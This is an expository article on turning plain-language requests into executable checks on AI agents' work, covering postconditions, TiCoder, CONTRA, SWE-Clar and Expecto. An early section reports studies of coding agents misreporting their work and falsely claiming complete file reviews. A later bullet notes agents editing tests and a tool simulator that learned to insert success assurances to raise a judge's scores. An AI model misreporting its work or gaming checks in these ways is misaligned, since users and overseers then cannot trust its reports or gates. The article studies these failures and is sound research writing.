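# Turning plain-language requests into executable checks on AI agents' work

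## From a request to a check: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, such as reading files, running commands, editing code or sending messages, and then reports what it did. People mostly set the task in ordinary language. Before anyone relies on the result, a person or a machine has to decide whether it meets the request. An acceptance check is a procedure that makes this decision by returning pass or fail. Tests, permission rules, proof checkers and second language models can all serve as acceptance checks. An acceptance check becomes a gate when the work cannot continue until the check passes. Turning a request into a gate is hard because the request leaves out much of what the person wants, and a machine needs a definite condition to evaluate.

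Programmers faced versions of this problem long before AI agents. In test-driven development, a programmer first writes a failing test and then writes the code that makes it pass. In acceptance-test-driven development, customers, developers and testers agree on the tests before anyone builds the software. Testing researchers call a procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour a "test oracle", and they call the difficulty of getting one the "oracle problem". *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to William Howden in 1978.

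### Why the agent's own report cannot be the gate

The easiest gate would be to accept the agent's statement that it has finished. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 logged coding sessions for places where a developer objected to or corrected the agent, and found 16,118 such episodes. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of them and misread what the developer wanted in 26.95%. In 44.10% of those misreadings, the request had left an important gap, which the agent filled with a plausible guess. For example, one agent took "pagination" to mean infinite scrolling when the developer wanted pages to click through.

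Those are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents misreport in general. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, came closer by comparing a sample of 435 work reports with the records of what the agents had done. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of the reports. Their standard is strict, since they count a claim as unfaithful if it goes beyond the evidence, even if it later turns out to be true. But the cases they describe are serious. One agent reported that its fix created the missing tables in a database. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because every block of database commands began with a comment and the new routine discarded such blocks.

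In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used a simpler criterion and found similar results. They asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, and counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to it reached the model. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its final response either claimed a full review or didn't mention the untouched files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file.

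The traditional alternative is to have people read everything, but this is already under strain. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms and found that adopting coding agents raised the lines of code written by 30%. The number of finished work items did not rise measurably, and their estimates rule out a gain above 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more of the code back for revision.

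### One request, two readings

Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". Lahiri illustrates it in *Intent Formalization* (2026) with a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1,2,3,2,4], a program could keep one copy of each number and return [1,2,3,4], or drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1,3,4]. Both are fair readings of the request. A language model typically writes a one-line function that keeps one copy, so a user who wanted [1,3,4] gets clean code that runs but returns the wrong list.

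Larger requests have more gaps. Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, gives the example "Add photo sharing to my app", which doesn't specify file formats, size limits, storage or who may delete a photo. According to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), people tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, though something else may seem obvious to another reader. Agents often don't ask about these gaps. In *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous coding requests, the most common failure when a model has only one turn to respond is to assume the most likely reading and write the code without saying so.

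A specification states what a result must satisfy and leaves open how to produce it. One common form is the postcondition, a condition that a function's output must meet given its input. For the user who wants every repeated number gone, Lahiri gives a two-line postcondition in Python, which with other variable names reads:

```
assert all(numbers.count(n) == 1 for n in output)
assert all(n in output for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1)
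```

The top line requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input. The bottom line requires every number that occurs once in the input to appear in the result. Together they reject [1,2,3,4], because 2 occurs twice in the input, and accept [1,3,4]. The example comes from *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023), where GPT-4 produced only the top line. An empty list passes the top line because it contains no number that could break the rule, but it fails the bottom line because 1, 3 and 4 are missing.

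The list [1,1,3,4] also passes both lines of the postcondition, because 1, 3 and 4 each occur once in the input and all of them are in the result. Neither line limits how often a number may appear in the output, so a function meant to remove duplicates could add them and still pass. Requiring `len(output) == len(set(output))` would fix this. The list [4,3,1] would still pass, and whether it should depends on whether the user cares about order, which the request doesn't specify. If order matters, the full condition is that the output equals `[n for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1]`. That expression is also a complete program for the task, so for a function this small, a check with no gaps duplicates the implementation.

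### Too strict and too weak

A check is too strict if it rejects correct work and too weak if it accepts wrong work. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) illustrates both problems with the task of finding the first position of a number in a sorted list. A check that forbids the answer -1, the usual signal for "not found", is too strict because it rejects the right answer whenever the number is absent. A check that accepts any position holding the number is too weak because the request was for the first. At the extreme, a vacuous specification such as `assert True` accepts everything.

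A single check can be both too strict and too weak. If the user wants [1,3,4] and the test demands [1,2,3,4], the test rejects the right program and accepts the wrong one. Using a check based on such a misreading as a gate is worse than having no gate, because the wrong program now arrives with a pass. A check that is too strict blocks work that someone may then look at, but one that is too weak produces only passes, which people have little reason to investigate.

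To find either error, you need to know which results are right. Barr and colleagues define a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, but add that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. Endres and colleagues point out that no check can establish that a postcondition matches an informal description, because the description has no exact meaning to match. Researchers therefore measure the errors against stand-ins such as test suites, deliberately broken programs or a reference specification. These help, but someone still has to decide that the stand-in is right. Lahiri concludes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". A second model can compare a check with its own reading of the request, but that reading may be the wrong one. Users are not perfect oracles either. Someone who asks to have duplicates removed may have no view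 about order until they see [4,3,1].

Researchers call the absence of these errors "soundness" and "completeness", but they disagree about which is which. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it is not too strict and complete if it is not too weak. *SpecRL* (2026), on training models to write specifications, follows the same convention. Barr and colleagues swap the terms, calling an oracle sound if it accepts only correct behaviour and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour. *Verus-SpecGym* and *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also use the terms this way. "Too strict" and "too weak" are clearer, because a finding that most generated specifications are "sound but incomplete" could mean that they let bad work through or that they block good work, depending on the paper.

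### The range of checks

Lahiri arranges checks on a spectrum from single examples to languages that generate the program from its specification. Property tests, which check that a condition holds for many generated inputs, fit between runtime assertions and formal contracts.

| Kind of check | Example | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output example | [1,2,3,2,4] must give [1,3,4] | The program handles this input |
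| Runtime assertion | Lahiri's two lines at the end of the function | The condition held on this run |
| Property | The same two lines, tried on hundreds of random lists | No generated list broke the condition |
| Logical contract | The same condition, stated for all lists, with a proof | The condition holds for every permitted input |
| Domain-specific language | A description of a network message's layout, from which a tool generates the code that reads it | The code matches the description |

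Tests cover finitely many inputs, and a program can pass them all and fail on the next one. An assertion left in the running program covers every input that turns up, but it slows the program somewhat and detects a violation only when it happens, which may be too late for a gate that has to decide beforehand. A proof covers all possible inputs. Languages such as Dafny and Verus let a programmer write a contract next to the code, and an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, does most of the proving. Lahiri describes 3DGen, a system in which models translate the prose of internet standards into a specialised language for data formats. A verified compiler then produces the parser, the code that reads messages in that format. The system has produced parsers for 20 network formats.

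The table orders checks by how much a pass covers, but a check that covers more can still test the wrong condition. For example, a function that finds the numbers occurring once in the input and returns that list twice over would turn [1,2,3,2,4] into [1,3,4,1,3,4]. This function provably satisfies Lahiri's postcondition for every possible list, yet the check that covers the least, a single example with the answer [1,3,4], catches the fault. Wang and colleagues show the same weakness in a contract that Verus accepted. The function was supposed to return a shortest list from a collection, but the contract fixed the length of the result without requiring it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1,2] and [3], the contract would allow [9].

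For this reason Lahiri treats the levels as complementary, with examples serving to test postconditions and postconditions guiding proofs.

### Lahiri's case that specifications are the bottleneck

Lahiri argues that better code generation will not close the intent gap. Agents already write code faster than people can read it, and their mistakes tend to look correct. Tools that check code against a specification have matured over decades, but they can't be used until someone supplies the specification. Language models can now draft specifications as well as code, but specifications that someone has good reason to trust are still scarce. Because only the user can vouch for a specification, Lahiri aims to use the user's attention sparingly, getting as many correct specifications as possible from each question.

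Chen and Stratton's firms fit the first part of this argument, since code became easy to produce but remained hard to review. Lahiri also calls formal specifications the only scalable way to check generated code against intent once people stop reviewing it. That claim is harder to accept. Yang and colleagues built a detector, based on the model GPT-6 Astra, that compares an agent's report with its records without using a formal specification. On 419 reports, it scored 93.06% on macro-F1, a measure that weighs faithful and unfaithful reports equally. But the detector checks something narrower than intent, because an agent can accurately report that it built infinite scrolling even if the user wanted something else.

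A more serious doubt is whether checks are easier to review than code, as the argument requires. In the duplicates example they are not, since the postcondition takes two lines to the program's one and has the subtler flaw. Lahiri answers that a check can be useful without being complete. A few tests of the cases where interpretations of the request differ may prevent most of the damage, and in larger programs one well-chosen condition on a whole data structure can replace hundreds of conditions on single functions. That seems plausible to a degree, but by Lahiri's own account the evidence comes mainly from benchmark problems, and it is unclear what a postcondition would mean for something like a machine-learning pipeline.

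Lahiri distinguishes intent formalization from autoformalization, the machine translation of plain-language statements into a formal language. For Lahiri, autoformalization starts from a complete text, all of which the formal version should capture. A user's prompt is incomplete, so a faithful translation of "remove duplicates" would preserve the ambiguity. Intent formalization has to add what the prompt leaves out, but it can be limited to the parts most open to misreading. Not everyone makes this distinction, and *Verus-SpecGym* also uses "autoformalization" for writing program specifications.

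### Five questions for any check

How well a request turns into an executable check depends on a few conditions, which are the same for a company's refund rules and a sorting function.

- Is the wanted outcome observable? Jackson, in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, distinguishes a requirement, which concerns the world around a machine, from a specification, which may mention only what the machine shares with that world. A developer may want photo sharing so that people use the app more. A check can establish that the app refuses an 11-megabyte photo when the limit is 10.
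- Is there a vocabulary for it? The rule that only the uploader may delete a photo, from Piskala's fuller version of the request, needs an app that records who uploaded what. A request to "clean up" a table of data, one of the examples in *ClarEval*, has no checkable meaning until somebody ties it to an operation such as deleting incomplete rows.
- Who settles ambiguous readings? If one model writes both the code and the check from the same misreading, the two will agree and the gate will pass.
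- Can the agent alter the check or the evidence? An agent with write access to the tests can edit them. Evidence is open to subtler influence: Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, where a model trained to simulate an agent's tools learned to add assurances of success to their output, which raised its scores from a judging model without making the simulation more accurate.
- Who reviews the check, and can they tell what it lets through? Lahiri's postcondition is two lines long, comes from a specialist and appears in an article about the quality of specifications, and [1,1,3,4] still passes it.

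## TiCoder: asking the user to approve tests

If the user alone can settle what a request means, a system has to choose what to ask them. TiCoder, a research system from Microsoft, asks about tests. It has a language model write many programs for the same request, finds an input on which they behave differently, and asks the user whether a proposed result for that input is right. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) introduced the system when coding assistants mostly completed lines and single functions. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) refined it and tried it with people.

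### The procedure

1. The user describes a function in ordinary language and gives its name and parameters.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests. In the benchmark experiments it wrote 100 programs and 50 tests per task. Each test pairs an input with an output that the model has guessed, so the tests can be wrong too.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
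4. It shows the user the test that divides the candidates most evenly.
5. The user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined". "Undefined" means that the function isn't supposed to handle this input, such as a negative number given to a square-root function.
6. A "yes" discards every candidate that fails the test, and a "no" discards every candidate that passes it. "Undefined" discards nothing.
7. After a fixed number of questions, or when the tests run out, TiCoder returns the approved tests and the surviving programs. It ranks the programs by how many of the generated tests they pass.

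Step 4 chooses a test by its score, min(*p*, *f*) / max(*p*, *f*), where *p* is the number of remaining candidates that pass the test and *f* is the number that fail it. An even split scores 1, and either answer from the user then eliminates half the candidates. A test that all candidates pass or all fail scores 0. If every split were even, six answers would cut 100 candidates to one or two.

Real splits are messier, partly because the score ignores candidates that crash. Fakhoury and colleagues describe a function that divides by the length of a list. The top-ranked test gave it an empty list. Eight candidates passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The score was 8/11, but the right answer was "undefined", so asking the question achieved nothing.

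The ranking in step 7 is unreliable without the user's answers. In another example from the paper, a wrong program passes all three generated tests, while the only correct program passes just one because the model generated the wrong expected output for the other two.

### Which elements do two lists share?

Lahiri illustrates the procedure with the request "Find the shared elements from two lists", which doesn't say what to do with repeats. The model proposes these tests:

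```
common([1,2,3], [2,3,4]) == [2,3]
common([1,2,2], [2,2,3]) == [2,2]
```

Suppose it has also written four programs, one of which misreads "shared" altogether.

| Candidate | Result for [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] | Result for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: each shared value once | [2,3] | [2] | Survives |
| B: every item of the first list that also occurs in the second | [2,3] | [2,2] | Discarded by "no" to [2,2] |
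| C: each shared value as often as both lists contain it | [2,3] | [2,2] | Discarded by "no" to [2,2] |
| D: every value from either list, once | [1,2,3,4] | [1,2,3] | Discarded by "yes" to [2,3] |

The test with repeats splits the candidates two against two and scores 1, while the test without repeats scores 1/3, so TiCoder asks about repeats first. A user who wants each value once answers "no", which eliminates B and C. D is plainly wrong but remains, because "no" rules out [2,2] without specifying the correct result. The test without repeats now separates A from D, and the user's "yes" leaves only A.

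The approved test stays with the code as a regression test, a check that later changes must not break. But the only approved test here is the one without repeats, and B and C pass it. If an agent later rewrote the function to behave like B, it would still pass, so the saved test doesn't enforce the user's decision about repeats. A second version of TiCoder fixes this by letting a user who rejects a test supply the right output. The saved test then requires [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] to give [2].

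Each answer to a yes/no question also gives little information. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) describes multiple-choice questions instead. Each option states a different behaviour for a whole family of inputs, and every candidate program fits exactly one option. For lists with repeats, one such question could separate A, B and C. Amazon's coding tool Kiro similarly asks two-option questions about requirements.

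### What disagreement reveals, and what it misses

Disagreement between candidates is a convenient signal because nobody has to know the right answer to detect it. If two programs return different results and only one result can be right, at least one program is wrong. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) proves that the amount of disagreement sets a lower bound on the model's error. Asking a model whether a request is ambiguous seems to work badly, at least with older models. In tests that included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) found that models called most requirements ambiguous, but only about half of the ones they flagged were.

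Agreement among candidate programs is much less informative than disagreement. If a model always takes "remove duplicates" to mean keeping one copy of each number, a hundred samples will all do the same thing and every test will score 0. A system that asks only when candidates disagree won't ask the user anything. TiCoder may still show the user a test, since its loop can run for a fixed number of questions, but the ranking no longer helps it choose an input that would reveal the misunderstanding. In the *Incoherence* experiments, disagreement detected more than two-thirds of the incorrect programs but missed the rest.

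The opposite error is also common, because programs can disagree over a clear request if some of them have bugs. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters using ClarifyGPT, an earlier system that turns disagreement among sampled programs into questions in words. The benchmark contained underspecified programming problems and a list of the questions worth asking. Averaged over four coding agents, only 16.59% of ClarifyGPT's questions matched a new one on the list, and it found 28.29% of the listed questions.

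Their own method, CONTRA, starts by having a model propose many questions, each with two plausible answers, and drop those that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, the model writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other. CONTRA runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. It keeps the question if, on some input, at least two of the three programs for each answer agree, but the two answers lead to different results. This means one buggy program can't cause a question to be kept. Because the model has to program both answers, CONTRA can also reach an interpretation the model would never have chosen unprompted, but only if the model thinks of the question.

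CONTRA raised precision to 45.42% but found only 38.01% of the listed questions. GPT-5.5 solved 64.63% of underspecified tasks with CONTRA, slightly more than the 62.50% it solved when it decided for itself whether to ask.

### The early results

Those gains are much smaller than TiCoder's. The 2022 experiments used OpenAI's Codex model on MBPP, a benchmark of short Python functions that an entry-level programmer should be able to write. Asking the user one question raised the share of tasks on which the first program returned was correct from 48.39% to 70.49%, and asking up to five raised it to 85.48%. For 90.40% of the tasks, TiCoder obtained a useful test consistent with the user's intent after an average of 1.69 questions.

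The researchers simulated the user's answers by running a hidden reference solution instead of asking people, so every answer was definite and correct. Fakhoury and colleagues did the same in 2024 and describe their results as an upper bound on what real users would get.

Much of the improvement probably had little to do with ambiguity. Codex wrote many buggy programs, and a user's "no" can remove those as well as programs that misread the request. TiCoder also chose from 100 programs, while the baseline was one program drawn at random. TiCoder is therefore useful with a weak model that is sometimes right, but it can't help when none of the model's programs is correct. CodeGen-6B, a small open model in the 2024 experiments, produced at least one correct program in 100 attempts on only 43.55% of the tasks in HumanEval, another set of short functions. Five yes/no answers raised its accuracy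 from 11.41% to 29.56%.

Fakhoury and colleagues also tested GPT-4. It solved 67.13% of the MBPP tasks from the description alone, 80.88% when its prompt contained all the benchmark's validation tests, and 81.56% with TiCoder and one simulated answer. Running the candidates against one well-chosen test was thus about as effective as putting every test in the prompt, though TiCoder again had many more programs to choose from.

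### The study with 15 programmers

The controlled study tested whether the procedure helps real people. In a later article, Lahiri calls the participants professional developers, but the study lists six people from industry and nine from academia. Each participant worked on three MBPP functions, which recognise two lowercase words joined by an underscore, find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, and find the largest product of a rising run of numbers.

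For every function, participants had up to 15 minutes to decide which of the suggested programs, if any, was correct. There were five suggestions, four of them buggy. Each participant used a different assistant for each function:

- a control, which simply displayed all five programs
- TiCoder with yes/no questions, which asked about two tests and removed the programs that conflicted with the answers
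- TiCoder with outputs, which gave two inputs and asked the participant to supply the results

The researchers rotated the pairings and the order so that neither a particular function nor practice would favour one assistant.

| | Control | TiCoder, yes/no | TiCoder, outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evaluations | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Cognitive load, 0 to 100 | 45.46 | 28.00 | 29.52 |
| Mean time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |

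Participants' cognitive load, which they rated themselves on things like mental demand, effort and stress, fell significantly with both versions of TiCoder. The gain in correct evaluations was significant only for the yes/no version, and the differences in time were not significant. Lahiri adds that a majority of participants preferred TiCoder, but the 2024 paper has no preference figures.

A rise from 40% to 84% is large, even with so few people. But the researchers had selected tests that would catch one or two of the buggy programs, so the study shows how much TiCoder helps when its tests are well chosen. They also answered participants' queries about the task, to imitate a user who already knows what the function should do. The study is therefore evidence about reviewing code. It didn't examine whether seeing a test can make people notice a preference they had left out of the request,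 which is the harder part of the intent gap.

The version that asked for outputs scored lower partly because of the missing-number function. Given [1,2,4,6], the smallest missing number counting from 0 is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed result accepted it, but half of the participants who had to supply the result themselves wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the model had proposed it. A wrong answer discards every correct program, and in this example it would also save the wrong result as a regression test.

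### Questions about whole projects

Since 2025, researchers have let agents ask questions, mostly in ordinary language, on much larger tasks. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) used 500 bug reports from open-source projects. Agents received the full report, a shortened one, or a shortened one with a simulated user who knew the missing details. The tested models never asked questions unless prompted to.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on whole projects instead of repairs. Its 100 tasks are based on software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. An agent gets an incomplete request and can question a second model, which plays the client and knows the full requirements. The agent then builds the software without further contact, and succeeds only if the result passes every acceptance test.

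| Percentage of tasks passed | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 6 | 5 |
| Questions before coding | 49 | 39 |
| Questions during coding | 26 | 13 |
| Full requirements from the start | 75 | 71 |

Asking questions helped far more here than on CONTRA's small problems, though some of the gain may come from learning how the tests would call the software, which agents were told to ask about. The agents also stopped asking early. When they began to build, the conversations had fully revealed only about a third to a half of the hidden requirements, on average across nine models. Agents did worse when they could ask questions during coding, and Li and colleagues suspect that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers.

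Unlike TiCoder's questions, these conversations don't produce executable checks, and an agent can understand an answer but fail to implement it. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that malformed historical data should cause an error while a valid empty history should not. But its program converted the input to a list before checking it, which turned a malformed input into a valid empty one. The hidden acceptance test caught the fault. Across the nine models, the share of all requirements that the agent explained correctly but its code failed to meet ranged from 6.1% to 7.8%.

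### The price of many candidates

TiCoder could in principle supply those missing checks, but it needs many complete programs to compare. Lahiri acknowledges that this becomes expensive for large blocks of code or tasks with several functions. As a rough guide, clarifying and building one project in *SWE-Clar* cost an average of $5.39 with GPT-6 Astra and $11.03 with Claude Fable 5.1. At those rates, five candidates would cost about $27 or $55, and 100 would cost about $540 or $1,100. GPT-5.6 Luna costs about ten cents per project, so 100 candidates would cost roughly $10.

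Even with cheap models, a test can compare programs only if it can call them all in the same way. TiCoder's programs meet this condition because the user supplies the function's name and parameters, but two agents building an application from scratch may choose different commands, file layouts and data formats. *SWE-Clar* had to specify these interfaces in advance.

Larger tasks also contain more choices. If a project involves ten independent two-way decisions and the model picks each side equally often, on average only one candidate in 1,024 will match the user's preferences on all ten. TiCoder's 100 candidates would probably not include a match, so it would have to use the user's answers to write a new program instead of selecting an existing one.

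One way to reduce the work is to sample something smaller than a program. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) translates each requirement into logic five times and uses an SMT solver to check whether the versions mean the same thing. It flagged 12 of 64 requirements for a hemodialysis machine, and for each disagreement the solver produced a concrete situation in which the versions differed. After clarification, all the translations agreed, although they could still have agreed on a wrong reading. *ClarifySTL* (2026) similarly compares several candidate formulas for one requirement and asks the user about the differences.

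Fang and colleagues take a different approach in a plugin for the coding agent Claude Code. The agent writes the program once. A second model then reviews the change for decisions that the request did not specify. If it finds a doubtful one, it writes a small patch with the alternative behaviour and a test that distinguishes the two. In their demonstration, the request was to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to a Python library for fetching web pages. The agent had made the library advertise every format that an underlying package could decode, including one called zstd, although the request mentioned only Brotli. Writing the code cost $0.47, and the review and comparison added $0.23.

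On 40 single-function changes to real Python projects, the plugin listed 262 decisions, including 116 that the second model's review found and the agent's own report omitted. Fang and colleagues did not measure whether this helped developers make better choices. The plugin's tests also need more care than TiCoder's because each one passes on the code the agent has already written. If a developer keeps such a test without deciding whether the behaviour is right, the test will enforce the agent's guess.

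## Postconditions written by models

Unlike an approved test, a postcondition covers every input, but someone has to write it, and few programmers do. In 2024, Endres and colleagues published a study of whether a language model could write postconditions instead, a task they called nl2postcond. The model reads the comment above a function, or some other description in words, and writes an assertion that the program can check against its own output. The researchers also needed a way to tell good postconditions from bad ones, and others have kept revising that method since.

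### The first results

The study used 164 short Python problems with an average of 775 tests each. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an open model, StarChat, each wrote ten postconditions per problem under each of four prompts. The prompts differed in whether they included a correct program and whether they asked for a postcondition in general or a simple one about a single aspect of the program's behaviour. Models tended to answer the general request with postconditions meant to capture the whole behaviour.

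A postcondition counted as correct if it held on every test. To test whether correct postconditions were also strong enough to be useful, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write 200 solutions to each problem and another 200 that each contained a deliberate error. They kept the programs that failed the tests in different ways, a median of 55 per problem, and counted how many each correct postcondition rejected.

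| GPT-4, given only the description | General prompt | Simple prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Postconditions that held on every test | 63% | 77% |
| Buggy programs that a correct postcondition rejected, on average | 85% | 52% |
| The same, without the deliberate errors | 81% | 40% |

Simple postconditions were right more often because they ruled out fewer results. The researchers classified 900 postconditions by hand, and 47.4% included a check of the result's type, such as whether it was an integer. Type checks rejected only 27% of the buggy programs, while equations relating the result to a formula rejected 89%. Only 17.5% of the postconditions included such an equation.

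The other half of the study used Defects4J, a collection of historical bugs from open-source Java projects. Each bug comes with the faulty code, the repaired code and tests that trigger it. A postcondition caught a bug if it held on the repaired version in every test and failed on the faulty version in at least one. Postconditions from GPT-4 and StarChat, pooled across two prompts and ten attempts per function, caught 64 of 525 bugs. The best single combination of model and prompt, GPT-4 with the faulty code in its prompt, caught 47.

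One of these bugs was in a library that formats help text. The comment specified the maximum number of characters per line, but the code padded later lines beyond that limit. GPT-4, given only the comment, wrote an assertion that no line exceeds the limit, and the assertion failed on the faulty code. Daikon, an older tool that infers conditions by observing a program as it runs, rarely finds such bugs because the conditions it infers from a faulty program usually allow the faulty behaviour.

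The experiment supplied inputs that trigger each bug and used the repaired code to discard wrong postconditions. A developer looking for an unknown bug has neither, and so would catch fewer than one in eight. In the best combination, 73% of the postconditions compiled and 39% held on the repaired code, so nearly half of those that compiled would have failed on correct code. In *SpecProbe* (2025), a small model trained specifically to write postconditions caught about 11% of the bugs in a set drawn from Defects4J, roughly as many as GPT-4o.

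### Scoring a check from examples alone

Endres and colleagues could score an assertion by running it, but specifications in a language such as Dafny often can't run because they contain phrases like "for every integer". *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) proposed scores that don't require a runnable specification or a collection of buggy programs.

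Let *T* be a set of pairs (*i*, *o*), each an input with its correct output. Let *A* be a set of pairs (*i*, *o′*) with the same inputs but altered outputs. For a check φ:

- φ is not too strict on *T* if φ(*i*, *o*) is true for every pair in *T*.
- The strength of φ is |{(*i*, *o′*) in *A* : φ(*i*, *o′*) is false}| / |*A*|, the share of altered outputs that φ rejects.

Checks need to be measured for both strength and whether they reject correct work, because a useless check can do perfectly on one of these measures. A check that always passes never rejects correct work but has strength 0, and `assert False` has strength 1 but rejects all correct work.

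Lahiri's main example is a request for the elements that two arrays have in common. GPT-4 wrote this specification, shown here with other variable names:

```
ensures forall v :: v in result ==> InArray(a, v) && InArray(b, v)
ensures forall p, q :: 0 <= p < q < |result| ==> result[p] != result[q]
```

The keyword `ensures` marks a postcondition and `==>` means "implies". The top line requires everything in the result to occur in both arrays, and the bottom line forbids repeats. Nothing requires the result to include all the common elements. Replacing the arrow in the top line with `<==>`, "if and only if", adds that requirement. For the arrays [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the two versions give:

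| Result | One-way version | Two-way version |
|---|---|---|
| [4,5], the correct answer | Accepts | Accepts |
| [6] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [4] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [5] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [], the empty list | Accepts | Rejects |

Neither version is too strict on this test. On the four altered outputs in the table, the one-way version has strength 1/4 and the two-way version 4/4. Lahiri's tool generated up to five random alterations per test, and the one-way version scored 0.6 on those. Strength therefore depends heavily on the choice of altered outputs.

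Lahiri evaluates "for every v" on a single example by replacing the body of the Dafny method with the test. The new body fixes the two arrays and sets the result to [4,5], and the verifier then tries to prove the postconditions. The tool repeats this with altered results, where the proof should fail. A failed proof doesn't strictly show that a statement is false, since the verifier may have been unable to find a proof. Lahiri argues that this is unlikely when the same proof has just succeeded with the correct output and only one value has changed. But verifiers handle concrete values poorly. To confirm that 97 is prime, for example, the verifier has to try every smaller number as a divisor. Partly for this reason, the tool handled only 64 of the 153 specifications in the dataset.

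### What the expert labels had missed

That dataset's creators had read each specification and labelled it wrong, weak or strong. Lahiri's scores mostly matched their labels. Strong specifications generally scored above 0.66 and weak ones below it. In one case, GPT-4 misread the request to remove duplicates, and its specification was wrong according to both the label and the score.

But at least three specifications labeled "strong" were too weak. One was the specification for common elements. Another, for finding the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, only required the result to be at least as large as every difference, so a million would usually pass. The third, for removing one array's elements from another, allowed the result to omit elements that should have stayed.

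Three more "strong" specifications rejected an output that the tests listed as correct, but the errors were in the tests. The dataset's creators had made mistakes when copying the tests from Python. One test, for example, gave the cube of 5 as 25.

The scores can't reveal a misunderstanding that the tests don't cover. None of the three tests for common elements contains a repeated value, so they can't show whether the line forbidding repeats is right. TiCoder had to ask its user the same question.

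### Expecto: one small predicate at a time

GPT-4's results suggest that models have difficulty writing a complete postcondition in one attempt. *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) divides the work into parts and checks each part as soon as it is written. A model writes the specification in an extended version of Dafny's specification language. It works from the top down and may use predicates (named conditions that are true or false) before defining them. For each new predicate, it gives only a name, the input types and a description in words.

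One of their examples is a programming-contest problem about a depot, a grid of *n* rows and *m* columns with walls in some cells. A bomb at (*x*, *y*) destroys every wall in row *x* and column *y*. The program must determine whether one bomb can destroy all the walls and, if so, where to put it. The problem includes only one sample case, a depot with a single cell that contains a wall, for which the answer is "possible", with the bomb at (1,1).

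Expecto's top-level specification, in simplified notation, is:

```
if possible:  ValidPos(x, y) and WipesAll(x, y)
otherwise:    for every valid position (r, c), not WipesAll(r, c)
```

Neither predicate has a definition yet. Suppose the model now defines ValidPos as 0 ≤ *x* < *n* and 0 ≤ *y* < *m*, counting from 0 as programmers usually do. Expecto inserts the values from the example, which gives:

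```
(0 <= 1 < 1) and (0 <= 1 < 1) and WipesAll(1, 1)
```

Expecto treats WipesAll as an unknown function and uses an SMT solver to check whether any choice of values for it could make the formula true. None can, because 1 is not less than 1, so the definition of ValidPos must be wrong however the model later defines WipesAll. Expecto returns the failed example to the model, which has up to three attempts to repair the definition. With 1 ≤ *x* ≤ *n* and 1 ≤ *y* ≤ *m*, the formula can be true if WipesAll(1, 1) is true, so the model goes on to define WipesAll using another predicate, IsWall, and then defines IsWall.

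The example shows whether to count from 0 or 1, which the description doesn't specify, but it rules out very little else. A WipesAll under which the bomb destroys only the wall in its own cell would also pass, because the one-cell depot has no other wall. A ValidPos that swapped rows and columns would pass too. An assertion that nl2postcond's simple prompt produced for this problem makes that swap. It limits the row number by the number of columns, so it would reject a bomb in row 3 of a depot with three rows and one column.

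Expecto also generates three candidates at each step and starts with the one that has the fewest undefined predicates. Without examples, it can still check that a specification is neither contradictory nor always true.

### Expecto's results

Lee and Heo used GPT-4.1-mini to compare Expecto with nl2postcond's two prompts. They ran the comparison on HumanEval+, the same 164 Python problems that Endres and colleagues used, and on 127 harder contest problems from APPS. They also used 501 methods linked to 336 bugs in Defects4J. On the first two benchmarks, a specification succeeded if it accepted every correct output and rejected more than half of the wrong ones. On Defects4J, it had to accept all the passing tests and reject at least one test that triggered the bug.

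| Benchmark | System | Succeeded | Too weak | Too strict | Both, or unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Expecto | 103 | 42 | 15 | 4 |
| | nl2postcond, general | 86 | 14 | 17 | 47 |
| | nl2postcond, simple | 83 | 53 | 16 | 12 |
| APPS | Expecto | 59 | 51 | 11 | 6 |
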